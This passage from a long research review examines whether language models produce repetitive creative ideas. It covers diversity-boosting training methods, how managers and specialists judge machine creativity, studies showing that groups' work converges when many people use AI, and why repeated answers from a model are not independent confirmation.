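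DARLING did less well when another team tried it on a different model. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and drew 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. The quality score rose from 90.5 to 93.6, but the number of different answers rose only from 18.1 to 20.5, a change within the margin of error. The researchers were promoting a rival method, though they trained DARLING for as long as its inventors had.

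One method leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second, small model to write a short hint for each prompt. Training rewards the small model when its hint leads to answers that are good, different from one another and different from what the answering model usually writes. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression, one hint was to describe an object that should not exist in that era.

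With a new hint for every answer, Qwen3-8B gave 45.3 different answers in 64, although its quality score fell to 85.7. The hints also worked on models not used in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2.8 to 28.5 different answers in 64, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Giving each answer a new hint is similar to giving each session its own persona, but Albalak and colleagues did not include random personas among their baselines, so it is unclear how much the trained hints add to that simpler method.

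Other work from 2026 changes the reward or the training examples. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only in answers that pass a quality threshold, so a model cannot earn the reward with nonsense. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a diversity reward with direct comparisons between answers, and reports better and more varied role-playing. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) fine-tunes a model on text generated by switching between a base model and its post-trained version, which made stories more varied with little loss of quality.

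It is unclear whether any widely used assistant has had such training. In October 2026, Parikh still described it as something that might come to commercial products. Developers rarely publish their full training methods, so one could already be using it. Some recent Claude models give less conventional answers, which is consistent with such training but could have many other causes.

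## How managers and specialist creators judge machine creativity

A company will look for more variety only if someone notices that its model is repeating itself, and the person who commissions the work is often badly placed to notice. A manager could overrate a model for any of these reasons:

- They see only one or two samples, so they cannot see any repetition.
- They compare the samples with their own attempts and not with a specialist's.
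- The writing is fluent, and they take the polish for originality.
- The idea is new to them but stale to people in the trade.

All of these are plausible, but very little of the evidence comes from managers. No published experiment seems to have compared how managers and specialist creators judge the same unlabelled mixture of human and machine ideas. Most of the relevant studies used consumers or general readers. Like managers, these people lack a specialist's training, but they don't commission creative work, so their judgments are only indirect evidence of how managers would judge.

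### Studies of managers

Berg (2016) studied 339 circus professionals and found that creators predicted how much audiences would like new acts more accurately than managers did. Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016) reports that the managers did no better than people with no circus background. According to CU Management, creators overrated their own acts but were better than managers at recognizing the value of other people's more novel acts.

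People created these acts, so the study provides no direct evidence about machines. The managers' weakness was failing to recognise good novel ideas, which is different from seeing novelty where there is none. Still, a manager who undervalues unusual ideas might well be content with a model's conventional ones.

Advertising executives seem to overestimate how much young people like AI-made adverts. MarketingProfs' *AI ads the perception gap between marketers and consumers* reports a survey by IAB, an advertising trade body, in which 82% of 104 US executives believed that consumers aged 16 to 43 felt positive about such adverts. Only 45% of the 505 consumers surveyed did. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how far off the executives were, since an executive who thought that 55% of consumers were positive could also have said yes. The survey asked about AI adverts in general rather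 than particular ones.

In the 2025 study *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, 200 managers and consultants rated marketing campaigns that people had made with AI help. Their ratings correlated at 0.72 with a language model's. But no specialists rated the same campaigns, so the study cannot show whether the managers were too generous.

### Judging one idea at a time

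The product ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues collected show what someone might conclude from single samples. In Study 1a, college-age Americans rated ideas from MBA students and GPT-4 on a five-step scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers scored the steps as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% and averaged each idea's ratings. In Study 1c, a separate panel rated how novel each idea was compared with other products they had seen.

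| Source of ideas | Purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4 without examples (100 ideas) | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples (100 ideas) | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

GPT-4 produced half of the ideas but 35 of the best 40. An idea from GPT-4 therefore had a 17.5% chance of reaching the top tenth, seven times the 2.5% for a student's idea. A manager impressed by one of these ideas would have been right about it, at least by the standard of what buyers say they want. (Purchase intent isn't sales, and the competition was a random selection of students' ideas, not the work of professional product designers.)

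GPT-4's ideas were only about four percentage points less novel than the students', though the difference was statistically significant. As a set, however, GPT-4's ideas had nearly twice the average similarity of the students'. So people who rate ideas separately may notice very little of the repetition in a pool, as the first explanation suggests. Seeing more ideas may not help unless someone asks about repetition. Each rater saw 40 ideas, but the question was about products they already knew, not about the other ideas on the list.

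Specialists who see single samples have the same difficulty. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy make 11,012 choices between two anonymous answers from different models, on briefs for 100 brands. The choices showed little difference between the models, and the top one would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time.

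The researchers then drew ten answers per brief from each model and compared their embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were among the most varied, although it ranked near the bottom for campaign ideas. An agency that chose a model by comparing single ideas could therefore reject one that gives more varied answers than most. Bhat and colleagues work for Springboards.ai, which sells AI software to advertising agencies. Their comparison did not include any human ideas.

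### Whether polish explains the ratings

In Study 1b, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in the style of its own ideas, which lengthened them from an average of 63 words to 82. New raters scored the originals and the rewrites, and no rater saw both versions of an idea. Purchase intent rose by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 2.3 points. GPT-4's ideas had led the students' by six to nine points, so better writing cannot explain most of that lead.

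The researchers point out that MBA students have had a lot of practice at pitching, so polish might do more for ideas from less practised writers. Polish didn't raise purchase intent for these products, but the raters didn't score originality, so the study can't show whether polish makes an idea seem more original.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US graduate writing programmes. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. All followed the same instructions, which described the content and included 20 sample excerpts. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

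The trained readers preferred the human prose by nearly three to one, choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time. The general readers favoured the AI's prose for quality, choosing it about 57% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the odds ratios the researchers report, 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one. Because each reader had to choose one of the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage.

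The trained readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On writing quality, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A manager who is a general reader can't assume that their taste matches a given customer's.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave. Judges without training often praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and how a passage achieved its effect. This fits the idea that outsiders reward polish, though they were judging quality and may simply value clarity. Trained writers could also favour polish, and one worried afterwards about having been "looking primarily for just readability".

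There is some evidence that trained readers notice stale writing that general readers accept. The more strongly a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. Stylistic features, especially cliché density, accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalise such passages. The instructions fixed the content of every passage, so the result applies only to stale phrasing and not to stale ideas.

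### How training on an author's books reversed the result

Chakrabarty and Dhillon had three experts judge each pair of human and AI passages and counted the majority verdict. With ordinary prompting, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs.

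This probably doesn't independently confirm the 2025 paper, because both papers describe the same task with 28 expert judges and report closely matching results. If three readers each independently choose the AI passage 27% of the time, a majority will choose it about 17% of the time, which is consistent with the majority choosing human writing 82.7% of the time.

The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. Its writing was also compared with other writers' imitations of the author, not with the author's own work. But the result shows that these experts disliked the default style of machine prose rather than machine prose as such, and fine-tuning removed much of that style for a median cost of $81 per author. A specialist who has seen only a standard assistant's writing could therefore underrate what a model can do.

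Readers saw only one passage from the fine-tuned model for each author, so the reversal doesn't show how much the model's repeated answers would resemble one another.

### Which people the model has to beat

No study seems to have measured whether managers compare a model's work with their own attempts, but it could matter whose work the model's is compared with. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, in *The Reader is the Metric*. The table shows four of the sets.

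| Readers | Human writers | Readers' preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| Critics | Patricio Pron, a Spanish-language novelist | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

The business students are the closest to managers, and they preferred the synopses of a small model far weaker than GPT-4. But further down the table, the readers are more expert and the human writers more accomplished, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference is due to the judges and how much to the competition. Marco and colleagues also cite a study in which general readers preferred AI texts even to Shakespeare's, so untrained judges may favour the machine even against a strong competitor. None of these comparisons has specialists judging a model against average writers.

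For each reader, the researchers trained a program to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, using 17 measurable features of the text. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. One group, mainly non-experts, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. Each set of ratings came from only one kind of reader, so the groups may differ partly because they read different stories.

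PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a meta-analysis of 17 blind experiments whose human participants ranged from students and online workers to professional designers. Averaging the results doesn't settle which of these groups the model should be compared with. A manager needs to know how it compares with the people they would otherwise hire.

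### When specialists find machine ideas new

In a blind review of research proposals about language technology, 79 experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of 49 human experts who wrote on the same seven topics. New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* reports that the researchers paid $300 per human idea, with $1,000 bonuses for the best five, and used a language model to give all the proposals a similar writing style. The Decoder's *AI-generated research ideas are more novel, but there is a catch* adds that the AI's ideas might be harder to carry out.

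*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested what happened when researchers carried out 43 such ideas. When each of the 181 reviews was counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher than the AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. When the scores were averaged for each idea, no difference was significant. The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. Scores also fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas once they had been carried out, on novelty as well as on the other measures. Experts may therefore judge AI ideas to be better and more novel on paper than in practice.

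Many creative workers say that AI makes work more alike. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), a survey of 500 UK creative professionals, found that 63% of writers and journalists agreed with the designers. 70% of respondents worried that AI would limit opportunities or replace roles, so many had a personal stake in the answer. But 94% used AI in some part of their work, and they may have seen far more of its output than the managers who commission them.

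The survey's wording weakens the result further. According to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, 78% agreed that AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences" than human work. This statement combines two claims and leads respondents towards agreeing. Respondents did not compare unlabelled examples, so the survey records what creative workers believe, not whether they can recognise the problem.

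### Specialists disagree too

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that some disagreement among professionals reflects real differences in taste and shouldn't count as error. They had 28 creative professionals compare and rate AI-generated images, videos, web pages and app designs at the ideation, mockup and refinement stages. The professionals mostly agreed about faults that anyone can check, such as unreadable text. Once the work was technically acceptable, their choices depended more on taste. One reviewer called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", and another thought it looked cheap.

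The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking. From the ideation stage to refinement, it rose from 0.345 to 0.549 for advertising images and fell from 0.484 to 0.333 for web pages. Five raters who ranked at random would average about 0.2, so agreement about early advertising ideas was only modestly above chance. If a manager asks only one specialist, the answer may reflect that person's taste.

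The panel was small, and the researchers did not draw repeated samples, so the results don't show whether professionals notice repetition. Most of the researchers work for Contra, a network of freelance creatives, which has an interest in showing that professional judgement matters. In an earlier Contra survey of 50 creatives, 80% thought that AI would enhance creativity, and 66% said that they earned more by using it. These respondents were much more positive about AI than those in the UK survey.

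### Where managers have a point

A company that sells to the public needs to please buyers more than experts, so it may lose few sales if designers find its product predictable but customers like it. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, ideas that seemed more novel did not have higher purchase intent (the correlation was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero). Experts' opinions matter more when they are the buyers, as literary editors are, or when they can predict what buyers will want.

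Berg's creators predicted audiences' reactions better than managers did, which is a reason to consult specialists even about popular taste. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* quotes Berg as concluding that people's forecasts of new ideas probably get worse, or at best no better, as they learn more about their field. Asking a sample of buyers is safer than relying on a manager's or specialist's forecast.

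A manager who hires one freelancer instead of using a model still gets limited variety, because individual specialists repeat themselves too. In the fitness study by Deng and colleagues, people stuck to their earlier ideas about as much as GPT-4o did within a session. Professional training can also narrow ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. Staff who used AI gave more balanced proposals whatever their background.

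Companies don't usually have a large crowd to consult, either. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* describes a comparison of models with 467 people. The researchers noted that most real brainstorming sessions involve fewer than ten people, then asked how large a group would match one model asked ten times, which is closer to the choice most managers face.

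### A blind test on one brief

A company can find out whether its managers are overrating a model by collecting three sets of twenty ideas for the same brief: one idea from each of twenty specialists, twenty ideas from one specialist, and one idea from each of twenty fresh model sessions. The first set shows the range of ideas from different people, and the second shows the range from one person. Comparing the model's ideas with both sets shows whether the model could replace a panel, a single freelancer or neither.

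1. Give everyone the same written brief, including any background about the brand and its customers. The specialists should work alone and without AI. Record the model's version and settings, and keep every sample.
2. After the twenty specialists have given their first ideas, choose one by lot to continue to twenty. If the budget allows, have three or four continue and treat each person's list as a separate pool, because one specialist may be unusually repetitive or inventive.
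3. Rewrite the ideas in one neutral style and have someone check that the rewriting has not removed or added anything. For slogans or prose, where the wording is the product, standardise only the layout.
4. Mix the ideas in random order and hide their sources. Recruit managers, specialists who did not contribute and likely buyers as judges, and report each group's scores separately.
5. Have the judges score each idea separately for quality and for originality. Hu and colleagues first had their judges rate practice ideas and discuss the results, so that they used the scale in similar ways.
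6. Show other judges pairs of ideas from the same pool and ask whether both express essentially the same idea. Twenty ideas make 190 pairs, which several people can share. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) used a similar question for research proposals, with "unsure" as a possible answer.
7. Finally, show each pool as a whole, still unlabelled, and ask which one the judges would most like to develop.

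Human judges are preferable for assessing creativity, because the language models that Bhat and colleagues tried as judges agreed only weakly and inconsistently with advertising professionals.

The company should also decide how much variety is worth before it sees the results, because anyone who sets the value of extra ideas afterward can choose the winner. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 148 product-design teams. Teams given a model only after their main search for ideas submitted 73% more proposals than teams without one, but expert raters did not find the proposals detectably more creative. Adding just 0.1 points per proposal to a team's score put the teams with late access ahead.

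Small additions to the study can test each source of misjudgement. Some managers can rate the model after seeing two samples and others after seeing all twenty, and half of all the managers can write their own idea first. Some judges can score the original wording instead of the neutral version. The table shows how to interpret the main results.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model's ideas score well singly, but many pairs match | Useful for one idea, poor value for twenty |
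| The model has as many different ideas as one specialist, but fewer than twenty specialists | It could replace one person's list but not a panel |
| Managers' ratings of the model fall after they see all twenty samples | One or two samples had misled them |
| The model's lead in originality disappears in the neutral version | Judges had taken polish for originality |
| Managers rate the model's ideas as more original than specialists do | The ideas are new to managers but familiar to the trade |

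A test on one brief is enough to reveal heavy repetition but not small differences in average scores. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, the novelty scores of individual ideas had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 percentage points. With twenty ideas in each pool, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test would usually miss a gap of four points, which is what they found. A company that cares about differences that small would need to repeat the test on several briefs.

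## Creative work when many people use the same model

When two strangers give the same model the same request, they are running two separate sessions, so the similarity between sessions can carry over into their work. A company may choose a model after a careful blind test and still find that a competitor has launched much the same product. But people can also ignore the model's suggestion, change it or combine it with something else. Experiments that give a model to some people and not to others measure how much similarity remains after people have made these choices.

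### Better stories that are more alike

The first well-known result came from Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, to have the option of asking GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, or to have the option of asking for up to five. About 88% of the writers with access to GPT-4 used it at least once. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

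| Compared with writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Usefulness here means how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a published book.

The writers who scored lowest on the unrelated-words test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. With up to five ideas, the lowest scorers wrote stories that were 10.7% more novel and up to 26.6% better written, which put them level with the highest scorers.

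The increase in similarity was small in points, but it equaled about a tenth of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points. That range is a rough measure because the two most extreme stories determine it. Writers with access to GPT-4's ideas also produced stories about four points closer to those ideas than the unaided stories were. They had kept parts of the ideas the model offered them, which were similar from one writer to the next.

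The writers who could request five ideas had the largest gains in quality, and their stories were no more alike than those of writers who could request one.

### Nine people with the same toy

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, published in 2025, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed a series of experiments by Lee and Chung. Lee and Chung had randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT, a web search or neither. Each participant submitted one idea, such as a gift or a new use for a household item.

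Lee and Chung found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same gains, which ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show that new participants would have the same gains.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch studied how diverse pools of ideas were. Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's magazine, reports that ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* adds that the comparisons came from five experiments. They aren't 45 independent tests, because many of them must reuse the same ideas.

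In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of those from people without it. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The shared name is more convincing evidence than a similarity score, because nine people would hardly ever invent the same name by chance.

One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. The researchers suggest a ceiling effect, meaning that the task left ideas so little room to vary that a shared tool couldn't make them much more alike.

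The participants used old models. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's. The users also contributed to the convergence because they often typed similar prompts, which is hard to avoid when an experiment gives everyone the same task. People at work bring different problems and background to a model, so their results should overlap less, except when they compete to answer the same brief.

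### Why each person can gain while the group loses

A writer who uses the model's idea gets the whole benefit of a better story, but everyone who reads the stories or chooses among them loses variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. They add in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* that writers who learn that their AI-inspired work gets better ratings have a reason to use AI more, which could reduce variety further.

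A simple calculation shows why no single user seems to cause the problem. Suppose a share *f* of a large group builds on the model's ideas and everyone else uses their own. The chance that two randomly chosen members have the same idea is

*f*² × *s* + (1 − *f*)² × *h* + 2*f*(1 − *f*) × *m*

Here *s* is the chance that two ideas from the model match, *h* is the chance that two people's own ideas match, and *m* is the chance that an idea from the model matches a person's own idea. The table uses invented values of 60% for *s*, 10% for *h* and 5% for *m*.

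| Share of the group using the model | Chance that two members have the same idea |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 36% |
| 100% | 60% |

The first people to use the model make the group's ideas slightly more varied, because they bring in ideas that the others seldom have. Matching ideas become common only when many people use the model, and even then one more user changes the total very little. That user still gets a better idea from the model, so nobody has much reason to avoid using it.

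The experiments compare the two ends of this table, a group without the model and a group in which nearly everyone uses it. The effect they measure should be smaller in a real market, where some people don't use AI and others use different models or prompts.

The comparison with a social dilemma is also incomplete. Doshi and Hauser measured a loss of variety but did not show that anyone was worse off, and readers enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more. Any harm would fall on people who read many of the stories, but each rater read only six and judged them one by one.

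Two further experiments suggest that most of the narrowing happens while people are coming up with ideas. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, researchers describe a randomised experiment of their own based on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Captions became more alike when people used AI to generate them. When people wrote their own captions and used AI only to choose among them, the results were about as varied as those from people working without AI.

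In the other experiment, on story writing, the stories were most alike when AI created them and a person only approved the result. When people came up with the ideas and AI wrote the drafts, the stories were nearly as varied as stories people wrote without AI. So a team can keep most of its variety by having each member write down an idea before anyone uses the model.

### How large the effect is across studies

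In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. The researchers found no sign that publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, explained this effect.

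That is a small effect by the usual convention. If similarity scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a work made with AI would be more like the rest of its group than a work made without AI is like the rest of its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The gaps that Wenger and Kenett found between models and people were several times larger. The studies used different tasks and measures, but the contrast suggests that people add a lot of their own variety when they work with a model.

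In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) reports that narrowing was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed creative uses for an object. This seems to conflict with the ceiling effect, which would reduce narrowing on constrained tasks. Both could be right if a moderate constraint leads many people to accept the same suggestion, while a very tight one leaves them little variety to lose.

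People's ideas may also stay more alike after they stop using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran a seven-day laboratory experiment and followed up 30 days later. Without ChatGPT, people's creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike. People may have remembered the model's suggestions or learned its way of approaching a task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a similar lasting effect in their analysis but call the evidence preliminary because only a few studies have tested it.

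### Whether similar adverts perform worse

People usually worry that audiences will tire of sameness. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, came closest to testing this in a real market. They randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with another person or with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make adverts for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advert.

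People with an AI partner submitted 50% more adverts per person than people with a human partner, but two people still made more adverts in total than one person with the agent. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the agent adds to one person's output. Raters scored the AI-assisted adverts higher on text and lower on images.

The text of the AI-assisted adverts was also more alike. Its average distance from the typical text in its group was lower by 0.094, compared with a baseline of about 0.30. This is to be expected when 1,258 people all work with copies of the same partner, while people in the other group work with different partners. But part of the gap may arise because human pairs more often left parts of an advert blank, and an embedding model may place half-finished adverts further from the typical text.

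People who left more of the writing to the agent produced text that was better on average but more alike. Text from people who kept their messages to the task showed no loss of variety. Ju and Aral present such messages as a way to avoid the problem, but participants chose how to work with the agent, so those who gave clear instructions may simply have had clearer ideas of their own.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. Adverts from the two kinds of team did equally well on click rate, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Allowing for the margin of error, the click rate of the AI-assisted adverts could be anywhere from about 6% worse to 4% better, so a large difference is unlikely.

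For an advertiser, this means more adverts per worker with no visible loss in performance. But the experiment doesn't show that sameness is harmless. The main analysis compared the two kinds of team and did not test whether adverts that resembled many others performed worse. Ju and Aral also gave each set of five adverts its own group of postal areas, so hardly anyone would have seen many of the adverts. People who saw similar adverts from twenty companies every day might start to ignore them all, and the experiment was not designed to detect that.

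### Research that uses AI covers less ground

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign who gets AI, so a difference between the groups must come either from the AI or from chance, which statistical tests can account for. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to use AI. Researchers can compare users with non-users, or writing from before and after ChatGPT, but other differences between the groups or periods may explain what they find.

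In the largest study of this kind, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and papers that cited the same AI-using paper were 22% less likely to cite one another.

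Hao and colleagues measured how widely papers varied by turning them into embeddings, drawing samples and recording the distance from each sample's average to its most distant paper. A single unusual paper can change that distance, but a second measure, based on entropy, also showed that AI papers were more concentrated. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers. They overstate this result when they write in their summary that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", because they did not measure a decline in science as a whole. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. Hao and colleagues also say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

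The result also has little to do with chatbots that repeat themselves. Most of the papers used older techniques, such as programs that classify images, and these don't suggest research topics. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing is mainly due to data, because AI is most useful in areas that already have plenty of it.

If so, an AI tool that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development did not show the same shift toward less-studied proteins. So widespread use of one AI system can also broaden a field, if it lets people study problems they couldn't study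 before.

### Similar style and similar ideas

Studies of writing give more direct evidence about language models, but the results of the two largest seem to contradict each other. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar but losing the identity* (2026) describes an analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, of more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches. Writing styles had become more similar, but the overall meaning had not changed. Variability fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and language continued to become less complex where people used such models more.

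In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants, comparing those written before and after AI tools arrived.

The difference may come from how people use the model. Someone who writes a speech and asks a model to polish it keeps their own ideas but gets the model's style. Someone who asks what to write about and then writes the text gets the model's idea in their own words. News writers and academics may mostly use models to polish their drafts, while at least some college applicants may use them for ideas. The two studies also measured different features of language, so wording could have become more varied by one measure and less varied by another.

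Both studies compare writing from different periods, which makes it harder to identify the cause of any change. Colleges change their essay questions, for example, and news depends on events. A sudden change when ChatGPT appeared is better evidence of its influence than a slow trend, because few other influences would affect so many kinds of writing at once.

In a more controlled test than the 880,000-text study, the same researchers had language models edit writing by people who had completed a questionnaire about their personal traits. The writers' traits were harder to identify from the edited versions than from the originals. The people and the subjects were the same in both versions, so the editing must have removed the clues.

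Similar style and similar ideas do different kinds of harm. If every company's reports sound alike, readers may get bored and find it harder to tell who wrote what, but the companies can still disagree about important questions. Customers have less choice than they seem to have when ten companies describe the same product in ten different styles.

### When AI ideas make a group more varied

In one large experiment, AI made people's ideas less alike. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues recruited 844 volunteers from 48 countries, many of them through a newsletter for creative professionals. The volunteers ranked example ideas for using an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, then submitted one of their own.

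In the control condition, people saw the six most recent ideas from earlier participants as examples. In the other conditions, either a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. Each new idea then became an example for the next people in the same condition, in chains of 20, so the researchers could follow how ideas developed as people influenced one another.

When people saw only other people's ideas, successive ideas grew more alike. When they saw many AI examples, variety held steady or rose slightly, and the full pool of ideas was more diverse than in the control condition. The ideas scored no higher on an automatic measure of creativity. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect on diversity.

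This is consistent with Doshi and Hauser because the control groups differed. Their unaided writers saw no ideas from anyone, while the control group in this experiment had six human ideas to imitate. AI examples seem to have interrupted that imitation. In terms of the earlier calculation, these examples added ideas that the group would seldom have produced itself.

The task also limited how far people could rely on AI. They saw several ideas side by side and had to write their own. They could not ask the model for another idea or have it write the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure and argue that it is more common than active use, since many people see AI-generated text without asking for it. Their result supports adding a model's ideas to a stuck group discussion, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit when each person starts from the model's answer.

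### Whether people will try to stand out

Similarity could also correct itself. If competing adverts or novels all resemble one another, a different one should attract more attention, which would give creators a reason to avoid the model's usual answers. In *A Theory of Information, Variation*, Ghafouri (2025) also treats homogenisation as only the first stage of a more complex process.

A novelist or advertising agency whose income depends on standing out might use the same model quite differently from the people in these experiments, who had little reason to be different. Doshi and Hauser's writers didn't compete and had no financial incentive. Ju and Aral offered two $100 prizes based on the number, quality and performance of the adverts, not on how unusual they were.

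This correction can happen only if people notice the similarity, which they can't do from their own session alone. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' control condition, people saw one another's ideas and received feedback on how unusual their own were, but their ideas still converged. That is only weak evidence against the argument, because the feedback came after each idea and people earned nothing for being unusual. A better test would show writers one another's work over several rounds and pay them more when readers could tell their stories apart.

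## Using repeated answers to make decisions

People making decisions can easily mistake a repeated answer for confirmation. Suppose an executive asks a model in ten fresh sessions whether her company should enter a new market, and the answer is yes nine times. She would be wrong to infer from this that nine advisers out of ten favour the plan, or that it has a 90% chance of success.

### What nine yeses out of ten show

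The ten answers estimate how often this model answers yes to this wording. With so few samples the estimate is rough, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Ninety more samples would narrow that range, but she would learn nothing new about the market from them.

Advice can also be stable on questions with large consequences. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the broad patterns in a model's financial recommendations held when the researchers repeated their queries.

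The share of yes answers isn't a forecast either. A consistent adviser who gave entry a 60% chance of paying off might recommend it every time. Models are also poor at answering in set proportions. All the models tested in *Failure to Mix* (2025) failed to follow the requested probability distributions.

To learn about the market, the executive would need to know how often the model recommends entry when entry is a mistake. Suppose half of the markets she considers are worth entering, and the model gives at least nine yeses for 95% of the good markets and 85% of the bad ones. Getting at least nine yeses would then raise the chance that this market is good from 50% to only about 53%. If nine of ten independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, said yes, the chance would be above 99%.

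### How many independent opinions the answers are worth
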